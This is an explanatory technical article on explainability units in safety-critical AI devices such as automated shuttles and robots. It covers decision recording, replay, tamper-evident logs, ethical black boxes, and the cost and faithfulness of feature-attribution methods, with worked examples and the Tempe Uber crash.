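# Explainability units in safety-critical AI hardware: what a device can reveal about its decisions, and to whom

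## What is an explainability unit and where does it sit in a device?

An explainability unit is the part of a device that records, computes or reports the reasons for an AI system's decisions. It may be a circuit, a program or a layer inside the AI model. The devices covered here are cars, aircraft, robots and medical instruments whose AI is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong action can injure or kill someone. Most of the recent evidence comes from automated driving. That danger makes safety a top priority for everyone involved in the field (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*).

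The term "explainability unit" describes a function rather than a standardised part. Data recorders, explainer programs and research prototypes each perform part of that function, and few devices combine them. The closest term in the literature is "explainer", which *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines as a system, or part of one, that supplies the needed information to a recipient. Working examples are scarce. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found only 24 that fitted their definition of a self-explaining system, one that generates and outputs explanations of its behaviour while it runs. Many of the 24 presented only a concept or a proof of concept.

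### One decision, from sensor to brake

An invented case shows where such a unit might fit. An automated shuttle carries eight passengers through a business park at 36 km/h. The road ahead is empty, but a litter bin stands on the kerb, and a few metres beyond it there is a dark rectangle of fresh asphalt in the lane from a repair. The shuttle brakes hard, and a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist.

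The decision begins at the sensors. Cameras and laser scanners deliver a set of measurements, called a frame, ten times a second. Perception software turns each frame into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and here it lists a stopped vehicle where the asphalt patch lies. The list goes to the planner, which chooses the shuttle's next movement. Planners differ in how they choose. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner in which one component proposes several candidate trajectories (paths with timing) and another scores each for its likeness to human driving. The planner picks the trajectory with the highest score. With a stopped vehicle on the list, braking scores highest. A safety monitor, a separate and usually simpler mechanism that can override the AI's output, detects no problem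 with braking and lets the trajectory through. A controller converts the trajectory into commands, and the actuators, here the brakes, carry them out.

The same hard stop could have started at a different point in this chain. Kenny and colleagues saw such a case on a closed course, where their test car reliably stopped for a cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had not taken the cyclist into account and had picked trajectories that would have hit them, but built-in rules overrode it and forced the stop. An explanation based on the planner alone would have been wrong, so an explainability unit also needs the state of the safety monitor.

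Perception, and increasingly planning, runs on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers x from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which in a shuttle like this one stay fixed until the next software update, while the activations change with every frame. One run of the calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. An engineer can read these numbers, but there may be millions of them, and none is labelled "stopped vehicle" or anything similar. Sheh and Monteath (2026) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a printout of every weight and activation would accurately reflect the decision process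 but, for all but trivial problems, would be useless to a person.

The forward pass often runs on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks quickly and with little energy. The accelerator has to meet a real-time deadline, the latest moment at which its answer can still be used. Driving systems typically update 10 to 12 times a second, which, according to *Mozart* (2025), leaves 80 to 100 milliseconds for everything from perception to planning. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sparsity-Aware Autonomous Path Planning Accelerator with HW/SW Co-Design*, divide a vehicle's reaction time into computing, sending commands to the actuators, and the mechanical response. They calculate that at the shuttle's speed, each extra 100 milliseconds of computing adds about a metre of travel before the vehicle reacts.

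A deadline of this kind must be met on every frame, not just on average, because the one late frame may be the one that shows a pedestrian. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) therefore adds a watchdog to a camera-based perception system. When a frame is at risk of missing the 100-millisecond deadline, the watchdog publishes the previous map of occupied space, shifted to allow for the vehicle's own motion, and flags it as stale. In test runs with a stand-in workload, all 300,000 frames produced an output no more than 10.2 milliseconds after the deadline, but the full perception system still takes about 1.3 seconds per frame on the same board. Any explanation should include the stale flag, because a shuttle that brakes on an old map may be braking for something that is no longer there.

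There is little time to spare for producing an explanation. The driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes 99 milliseconds, against a typical requirement of 100. Such figures can also understate the total delay if they cover only the model. On the test vehicle in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a driving model called DriveVA met a much looser deadline of 1.2 seconds when only inference was timed, but every plan missed it when the timing also included getting input to the model and publishing its output.

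### Recording, computing and reporting

An explainability unit can do three jobs: record data about a decision, compute a reason for it, and report that reason. The stored data, called a decision record, includes the inputs, software version, intermediate results, output and state of the safety systems. For the shuttle, this would include the camera frame, the object list with the stopped vehicle, the candidate trajectories and their scores, and the monitor's result. The unit can compute the reason from this record or from the running model. Reporting puts the reason into a form its recipient can use, perhaps one line on a screen for the passenger and a data file for the engineer.

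The division follows the MAB-EX framework (monitor, analyse, build, explain) from *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019). The system monitors its sensor data and commands and analyses them for signs that something needs explaining, such as a passenger's question or a departure from its usual behaviour. It then builds an explanation from a model of causes and effects and translates it for the recipient. Blumreiter and colleagues designed the loop to be added to any computing system, and one version needs little or no change to that system.

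That version uses a tree of causes. The root is an observed event, such as "vehicle stops". Each branch holds a possible reason, a condition on the system's variables that would make the reason apply, and a sentence to show the user. In the shuttle, the program would check the branches, find that the object list contains a stopped vehicle, and report an obstacle ahead. This method needs little computation and is easy to inspect, but people have to write the tree by hand and can include only the causes they thought of. If nobody wrote a branch for "perception mistook asphalt for a vehicle", the program would report an obstacle even when that mistake caused the stop.

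A device may do one of these jobs without the others. Beyer and colleagues do not count logging as explanation, since a log leaves the reader to work out the cause. They also exclude methods that only rank the inputs by importance. A data recorder explains nothing by that standard, but it still belongs among explainability units because nobody can compute a reason later without a record. Beyer and colleagues also distinguish real-time explanations from post-action ones, which follow after a short delay, and forensic ones, which may need long analysis. The shuttle's passengers might want real-time explanations, its operator post-action ones, and an accident investigator forensic ones.

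### Four places for the unit

The unit can sit in the decision path, so that every trajectory passes through it before reaching the brakes. CW-Net, a planner that Kenny and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*), does this with a layer of named concepts such as "close to cyclist". The planner can't reach a decision until that layer has run, so the layer's running time counts toward the deadline.

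The unit can also run alongside the decision on the same chip, where it can read inputs and activations from shared memory and the brakes need not wait for it. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) describes a mobile-phone network whose graphics processors deliver an explanation within a few milliseconds of the AI's output, and engineers have fabricated a research chip, the explainable processing unit, that computes both the output and the explanation. But the two tasks compete for the hardware. Que and colleagues timed a small network on an otherwise idle graphics processor and found that its slowest frame took 1.07 times as long as the median. With an unrelated job on the same processor, the ratio rose to 2.13. An explanation program would also add a job to the processor. Moving it to other cores only partly helps if the cores share memory. On the board Que and colleagues used for their own system, the median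 time for one processing step rose from 52.5 to 65.1 milliseconds when they saturated the memory from the other cores.

A separate chip avoids most of this interference and may survive a fault that stops the main computer, but it has only the data that the main computer sends. In the system by Que and colleagues, a single intermediate map of the scene takes up 5.12 megabytes per frame, or about 51 megabytes a second at ten frames a second, and a network produces many such intermediate results. A designer will probably send only some of this data, and the explanation cannot use the rest.

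Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, address this problem of access by making all the data available in one place. Their design pairs an explainer with a decision-making program that works on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and leaves neural networks to narrower tasks such as recognising images. Other parts of the robot may exchange data directly only if the central pair receives the same data at the same time. In their worked example, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store, and its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. The explainer can answer because it holds the sensor reading, the belief that an obstacle blocked the way, and the change of plan that followed. For a question about the future ("why can't you go there?"), it would have the decision-making program test the instruction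 without carrying it out and report what prevents it. This is a design on paper, and it would suit the shuttle only if the shuttle's planner also worked on explicit rules.

The last option is to explain off the device, on a server or an engineer's workstation. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, contrasts a system that explains itself with one that a tool or an engineer explains from outside. According to the report, the advantage of a system that explains itself is that an explanation is available whenever somebody needs it. Off the device, an analyst can spend hours on the shuttle's half-second decision and rerun the network many times, if the on-board record is complete enough. The recorders that the law requires in some vehicles support this kind of analysis. One product can also combine locations by recording data on board, computing the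 explanation at the manufacturer and reporting it on a passenger's phone.

### True explanations and convincing ones

How far anyone can rely on an explanation depends partly on where the unit sits. A unit in the decision path can offer built-in transparency, meaning that people see the quantities from which the device computes its decision. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that does not affect the decision, so the shuttle would have braked in the same way without it. This procedure may run at the same time as the decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues observe that post hoc methods suit almost any AI system because they usually need only the system, its input and its output. Sheh and Monteath see a continuum between built-in and post hoc explanations, since a separate procedure that reads the network's internal values draws at least partly on the computation behind the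 decision. They also warn that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they are getting.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect what produced the decision.

Suppose the shuttle's screen shows "Braked for an object at the roadside" because the reporting program picked the nearest object, the litter bin. Passengers see the bin and believe the message, but it is false. A counterfactual test, which changes one thing and checks whether the output changes, exposes the error. When someone removes the bin and the shuttle drives the route again, it still brakes at the same spot. Kenny and colleagues saw this happen with a real car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car stopped there again after the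 researchers removed it. The planner had been responding as if to a stopped vehicle, though there was none.

For the shuttle, "Braked because the system detected a stopped vehicle" would be faithful, although no vehicle was there. Much of a faithful explanation's value is that it can describe a mistake. This one would lead an engineer to check the perception software, while the plausible one would lead a worker to move the bin. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models and adds that a convincing explanation can make a wrong output harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and that a claim that a model explains itself needs the same tests as any post hoc method.

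However, the tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two accepted measures may rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In a hypothetical case, the shuttle's network gives "stopped vehicle" a probability of 0.90, and an explanation highlights the asphalt patch. One test keeps the patch and blanks out the rest of the image. The probability is still 0.88, so the patch was sufficient. Another test blanks out only the patch. The probability is still 0.85, because the network also mistakes a tree's shadow for a vehicle. The explanation therefore passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice of test depends on what the explanation claims and what its user needs it for. An engineer who wants to stop the false braking needs the second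 test, because repairing the road surface would not remove the shadow.

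## What can a device record about a decision?

An engineer can blank out the asphalt patch and rerun the shuttle's network only if the shuttle stored the camera image and somebody kept a copy of the network. The decision record therefore limits what anyone can explain later. It has several layers, and each can be used to answer a different question.

A real crash illustrates most of these layers. On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from data the vehicle had stored.

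### From sensor data to clock times

Raw sensor data, such as camera images and laser scans, can show what was there to detect. For the shuttle, only this layer would reveal that the "stopped vehicle" was asphalt, because every later layer contains the same mistake. But raw data don't show how the software interpreted the scene, and one sensor may miss what another detects. On the Uber vehicle's video, the pedestrian becomes visible about two seconds before impact, although the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests.

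The list of detected objects shows how the perception software interpreted these data. In Tempe it labelled the pedestrian a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. To explain why this mattered, the NTSB also needed to know that the software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. The software then usually predicted that the object would stay where it was, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would walk into the vehicle's path.

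Each object on such a list normally has a confidence, the network's score for that detection. Suppose the shuttle's software accepts any detection above 0.50. An engineer would examine the cut-off if the stopped vehicle had a confidence of 0.52, and the network if it had 0.90. A detection with high confidence can still be wrong. The record should also include detections below the cut-off, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the network missed an object or the software discarded it.

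A record of the candidate trajectories and their scores shows why the planner chose one movement over another, and by what margin. If braking scored 0.81 and steering around the obstacle scored 0.80, a tiny change in the scene might have led the planner to steer, which could have spared the passenger a wrist injury from the braking. The record doesn't show whether the scoring method was sensible, and it omits any movement the planner never proposed.

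Activations are the most detailed record a device can keep and, without labels, the hardest to use. An engineer who has the exact input and weights can recompute the activations, so a device rarely needs to store them all.

A device needs two entries for the chosen action, one for the command and one for what the machinery did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for data recorders in robots, has separate fields for the position demanded of a motor and its actual position. If the shuttle's planner commanded gentle braking and the wheels locked, the fault lies in the brakes or their controller, though the two entries cannot show whether braking was a good idea.

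Entries from the safety monitor show whether something other than the planner determined the movement. The Uber system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in rule delayed braking by one second. Uber added the rule because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Without an entry for the rule, an investigator would see a recognised hazard and no braking, and might suspect a brake fault.

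A monitor's approvals also matter, because if the shuttle's log contains only interventions, an empty log could mean either that the monitor approved the braking or that it had already stopped working. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety system for small language models, avoids this ambiguity by recording every decision, including decisions to let a request through. Each entry gives the rule, the evidence consulted and the outcome.

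Human inputs show who was in control and what that person did. The Uber vehicle's operator told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. She could still have been looking at it without touching it, but a camera facing her showed her gaze directed at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet, until about a second before impact. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which draws on logs from driver-assistance systems, warns that the recorded time of a takeover may differ from the time of the driver's first input.

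People can also add facts that no sensor supplies. According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), companies ask safety drivers to log failures such as a car detecting objects that are not there. An attendant on the shuttle could have logged such a failure at the asphalt patch weeks before the accident.

Version numbers identify the software and weights that made the decision. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, so a test on the newer version could give a different result. A version number helps only if the manufacturer still has that version. The settings matter too. *ROCAS* (2024) reports that each module of a driving system has hundreds of adjustable parameters, such as the distance at which it brakes.

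Clock times let investigators put these entries in order, which can help them choose between two possible causes. The Uber system planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started before she took over. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues requires the recorder to log the robot's time alongside its own, in case the two clocks differ.

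### How much the shuttle can store

Suppose the shuttle has eight cameras of 2 megapixels each, running at 30 images a second, and each pixel takes up 1.5 bytes:

8 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 × 30 = 720,000,000 bytes, or 720 MB, a second

The object list, with 100 objects at 64 bytes each, updated ten times a second, produces 64 kB a second, less than a ten-thousandth of the camera data. Recording 50 candidate trajectories at the same rate adds about 182 kB a second, if each trajectory has a score and 30 points, each point has two coordinates and a time, and every number takes 4 bytes. The table compares these figures with those for the intermediate map that Que and colleagues described.

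| Data | Per second | Per ten-hour day | Time to fill 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All camera images | 720 MB | 25.9 TB | 23 minutes |
| Only the images perception uses (every third) | 240 MB | 8.6 TB | 69 minutes |
| One intermediate map | 51 MB | 1.8 TB | 5.4 hours |
| Candidate trajectories and scores | 182 kB | 6.6 GB | about 150 days of service |
| Object list | 64 kB | 2.3 GB | about 430 days of service |

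*Behavior Forests* (Reis, Rigoll and Sax, 2024) reports that a modern vehicle with cameras, radar and laser scanners can produce up to 40 GB of data a second. Compression reduces the volume, but the usual video methods discard fine detail, so a network may respond differently to the compressed image than to the original.

The shuttle could therefore keep its object lists and trajectories for months, but its images only briefly. The usual solution is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. A buffer for the last 30 seconds of all camera images needs 21.6 GB. When a trigger condition occurs, the device copies the buffer to permanent storage and usually adds the next few seconds of images.

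Buffer length varies widely between industries. An aircraft's flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). Event data recorders in cars cover roughly the last 5 to 10 seconds before the trigger, according to *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025), and store quantities such as speed, pedal positions and sideways acceleration. These can show that a car braked, but not what its software had detected. In Tempe, the factory-fitted modules held only 8 to 15 seconds, while Uber's system had recorded the whole trip of about 39 minutes on public roads.

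### When the trigger does not fire

The simplest trigger for recording is a threshold, such as a sharp drop in speed or the release of an airbag. These suit collisions that endanger the people inside the vehicle. One factory module in the Uber vehicle registered a sudden deceleration only if the speed fell by 7 mph (11 km/h) within a second. The vehicle slowed by only about 2 mph in the 0.7 seconds after it struck the pedestrian, and no airbag opened, so a recorder that relied on either condition could have missed the fatal impact.

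An airbag trigger would fail on the shuttle too, because the shuttle hit nothing. The buffer would overwrite the image of the asphalt thirty seconds after the hard stop, so no images would remain by the time a passenger reported a broken wrist that evening. A braking threshold would save the images in this case, but not in the opposite error, in which the shuttle fails to detect a cyclist and passes within centimetres at constant speed. The threshold would miss that error because the shuttle's own signals would look normal.

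Data can also fail to reach the manufacturer. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes this problem in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarizes its investigation into Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. For the most part, Tesla received crash data over the mobile network only if the car had fired an airbag or a similar explosive device and its antenna had survived and had a connection. Airbags open in 18 percent of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of in this way, so a crash rate calculated from these transmissions alone would be too low.

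Other triggers respond to unexpected behaviour. According to Reis and colleagues, Tesla records data when the driver's behaviour differs from the trajectory that the software predicted. Their own method divides a drive into patterns of changing speed and records a pattern only if it is new or has occurred fewer than five times. They tested it by repeatedly running through 5,973 artificially generated drives. It discarded 96 percent of the data overall, and by the fifth run it was discarding everything. This suits engineers who want varied examples for development, but it has a serious drawback for accident investigation, because a shuttle that brakes at the same patch every morning would soon stop recording the fault.

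A combination works better for the shuttle, which can store the object list, trajectories, monitor results and human inputs continuously, at about 9 GB a day, and save images only when a trigger fires. If a trigger fails to fire, the record still contains the entry "stopped vehicle", though nobody can check it against an image. A passenger's emergency button could also be a trigger.

### Running the decision again

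If the record is complete enough, an engineer can replay the decision by running the same software on the recorded inputs to reproduce the output. Playback, by contrast, shows the recorded data without rerunning the software. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which helped investigators build their timeline.

Exact replay requires the inputs as the software received them, in the same order and with the same delays. If a camera image reached the shuttle's planner too late and the planner used the previous image, the replay must also use the previous image. Exact replay also requires the same code, weights, settings and map.

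Perception software often follows objects over many frames, so the same image can lead to different decisions depending on the earlier frames. In Tempe, the predicted path depended on whether the software still held the pedestrian's earlier positions. The shuttle would have to save its internal state at the point where the stored images begin, or keep enough earlier images to rebuild that state.

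Some planners use random numbers to generate candidate trajectories. A computer usually calculates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the device doesn't record the seed, a replay of the decision may generate different candidates and choose a different trajectory.

The arithmetic can also differ. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An accelerator splits long sums among many small processors, and another chip or software library may combine the parts in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can move a confidence from 0.5001 to 0.4999 and remove an object from the list. An engineer therefore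 needs the same type of chip and the same libraries, set to add in a fixed order, or software that imitates them exactly. If the replay doesn't reproduce the stored object list and trajectory, something is missing.

Replay permits counterfactual tests because the engineer can change one thing and rerun the software. A log records only what happened, so it can show that the object list held a stopped vehicle and that the shuttle braked, but not whether the shuttle would have braked without the asphalt patch. In a replay, the engineer can edit out the patch, then the tree's shadow, then both, and see when the vehicle disappears from the list. For the same reason, the explainer that Luckcuck and colleagues designed needs more than stored data to explain why the robot can't follow an instruction.

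This kind of test fits established methods of accident investigation. Winfield and colleagues adopt why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. For links inside the software, investigators can use replay to test this by experiment instead of relying on judgement. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also generates counterfactual cases to assess, after an accident, whether an automated system's behaviour was intentional under a mathematical definition.

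However, replay from recorded images works only up to the first changed decision. If the shuttle no longer brakes, it moves on to positions from which its cameras recorded nothing, so the engineer needs a simulation from that point. Volvo, which had built the Uber vehicle, simulated how its own emergency braking, which was inactive during the Tempe crash, would have responded. In 20 simulations with different pedestrian speeds and angles, the car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the result depends partly on those assumptions.

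### Proving that nobody changed the record

A record is of little use if someone can edit it after an accident. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string of fixed length calculated from a file, helps detect edits because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The shuttle can sign the hash with a secret key held in a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the file still has the same hash.

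Each record can also include the hash of the one before it, so removing a record from the middle leaves a hash that doesn't match. Deleting the most recent records can be detected only if the shuttle has already sent its latest hash to someone else.

The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues has a weaker safeguard, a non-cryptographic checksum for each record. The checksum can detect accidental damage, but a person who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

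A valid signature shows only that the record has not changed since the device signed it. The recorder may have skipped the frame that mattered, or the camera's clock may have been wrong. If the reporting program wrongly wrote "braked for litter bin", the signature would still be valid. Cryptographic proofs about how a device computed an explanation address a different problem.

An independent source is a better check on whether the record was true when written. In the Tempe investigation, the vehicle's factory modules and Uber's system both recorded its movements, and the NTSB found the overlapping data consistent. Such a comparison can check speed and braking, but not how Uber's software classified the pedestrian, because the factory modules didn't record that.

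### The ethical black box

The best-known proposal to put such a recorder into every robot is Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argue that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, as aircraft do, because investigators could not otherwise establish how and why a robot caused an accident. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think using such robots without one would be irresponsible.

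Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot disturb the robot. The draft standard suggests that a robot could use its box to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?", but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would break the one-way rule if it read its own box.

Winfield began with model code for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Each log entry holds values for two motors, eight infrared sensors and the battery, plus a code for the decision (Winfield, *Back to Robot Coding part 2*, Robohub, 2021). An entry might contain code 2 for "turn left", an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". The project later tested another version on a robot called MIRO (*A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Robohub, 2022).

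The draft standard makes the decision code and the reason optional. In the operational records, almost everything except the times and checksum is optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any decision. By default, the standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. These intervals may suit a slow indoor robot, but the shuttle would travel 20 metres between sensor entries and 100 metres between images.

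In February 2024, the project tried the idea in a staged accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton that helps to lift loads. The exoskeleton's black box stored 12 values once a second. In the story, the wearer, Paul, gets into a scuffle in which a colleague falls, and later drops a box on himself while working alone. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the participants and examined the data.

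The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of the log. In the later accident, all values fell to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. But a broken recorder could also have produced a row of zeros, as came up in the discussion afterwards. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working.

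The trial supports the case for recorders, but a power cut is an easy fault to find in a log. The trial did not test whether a black box helps to explain a wrong decision like the shuttle's, for which investigators would need the object list and the planner's scores. Even with only 12 values, the trial's investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and asked for a tool to plot or replay them. They thought they should have examined the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive but misleading because it covers only part of what happened.

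## How does a chip compute an explanation after the decision?

The investigators in the exoskeleton trial struggled with 12 values a second. The shuttle's network may produce millions of activations for every camera image, so an engineer who wants to know why the network detected a stopped vehicle needs a program to condense them. The usual method, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the program often draws the scores as a heatmap. If the method works, the shuttle's heatmap should be brightest on the asphalt patch.

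Feature attribution runs after the decision and takes extra computing time and energy. A heatmap can also fail to show what the network relied on, and few engineers who build explanation hardware have tested for that.

### From the output back to the pixels

Many attribution methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the network's score for "stopped vehicle" by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2.

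A backward pass finds the gradients for all the pixels at once. Measuring them by changing one pixel at a time would take two million forward passes for a 2-megapixel image. The chip first runs the forward pass and selects an output to explain, such as the score for "stopped vehicle". It gives that output a value of 1 and works back layer by layer. At each connection it multiplies the value by the weight that the forward pass used there, and at each unit it adds up the products that arrive. The values that reach the pixels are their scores.

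Methods differ in how they treat the simple function inside each unit. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Let h be the number that entered the ReLU in the forward pass, and g the value that reaches it in the backward pass. Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury (2022), in *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge*, compare three rules:

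| Method | Value the ReLU passes back |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | g if h is positive, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | g if g is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | g if both h and g are positive, otherwise 0 |

The saliency map uses the true gradient. A unit with a negative input h outputs zero, and a slight change to h leaves the output at zero, so the unit passes no gradient back. DeconvNet ignores h and discards negative values of the backward signal g, which leaves only evidence in favour of the output. Guided backpropagation passes g back only where both h and g are positive.

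A network small enough to work by hand shows how much the choice matters. It has two inputs and three ReLU units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₂ − x₁

h₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + 1

output = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(h₃)

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = −1 and h₃ = 1. The ReLU replaces −1 with 0, so the output is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. In the backward pass, the three ReLUs receive 1, 1 and −1, the weights with which they enter the output. Each rule then passes back different values, which the chip multiplies by the weights of x₁ (1, −1 and −1) and of x₂ (1, 1 and 2):

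| Method | Passed back to h₁, h₂, h₃ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1, 0, −1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| DeconvNet | 1, 1, 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three methods applied to this decision, only saliency gives scores that match how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. Raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 2.2, and raising x₂ to 1.1 lowers it to 1.9, as the saliency scores of 2 and −1 predict. DeconvNet gives no score to x₁, the input with the larger effect, and guided backpropagation gives x₂ a positive score although raising x₂ lowers the output. A decision record that includes a heatmap should therefore name the method that produced it.

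### Comparing the input with a baseline

Gradients describe only small changes, which causes trouble when a network is already confident. If the probability of "stopped vehicle" is 0.999, slightly altering the asphalt patch may hardly move it, and the patch gets a score near zero even though the network would have detected nothing without it. Integrated gradients avoid this problem, known as saturation, by comparing the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of input, often a black image. The method fades the real image in from the baseline and averages the gradients along the way:

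φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, f is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A computer replaces the integral with an average over m steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) report in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* that m is typically 200 to 1,000 and that the explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as the decision.

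The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In the small network, a baseline of (0, 0) gives an output of −1. The gradient is (2, −1) all along the path, so x₁ scores 2 × 2 = 4 and x₂ scores 1 × −1 = −1. The scores add up to 3, the difference between the input's output of 2 and the baseline's output of −1.

The baseline can distort the result. The formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero. The shuttle's asphalt patch is dark, so the heatmap could be faint there even if the patch caused the false detection. A white baseline would avoid this but would give white pixels a score of zero.

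Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the input features. The method adds feature i to every possible subset S of the other features, measures how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature i, |S| is the number of features in the subset, and n is the total number of features. Features outside the subset are set to stand-in values, such as their baselines. With the baseline (0, 0), the small network outputs −1 with neither input, 2 with x₁ alone, −1 with x₂ alone, and 2 with both. Adding x₁ always raises the output by 3 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values are 3 and 0. Integrated gradients gave 4 and −1 with the same baseline, which also add up to 3.

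Calculating Shapley values exactly takes four forward passes for two features, and each extra feature doubles that number. An image divided into 49 patches has 2⁴⁹ subsets of patches, about 563 trillion, so in practice programs test a sample of them. With a sample of 16, the Shapley values in *XAI-on-RAN* varied between runs on the same input.

### Cheaper and dearer methods

Some methods alter the image and measure how the output changes, without using gradients. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image, RISE hides random parts, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the results of many such changes. These methods work with any network but need many forward passes.

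Grad-CAM saves time by going back only as far as a late layer of the network, whose units form small maps of the scene. It weights each map Aₖ by αₖ, the average gradient over that map, adds them up and discards negative values:

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

The result is coarse. On many networks it is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, which the program enlarges to the size of the image. The cells are large enough that the shuttle's asphalt patch and the litter bin could fall in the same one.

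Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on eight image classifiers. They used 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels and a single graphics processor:

| Method | Mean time per explanation |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 ms |
| Saliency map | 31.9 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 480 ms |
| RISE | 670 ms |
| LIME | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion | 11 s |

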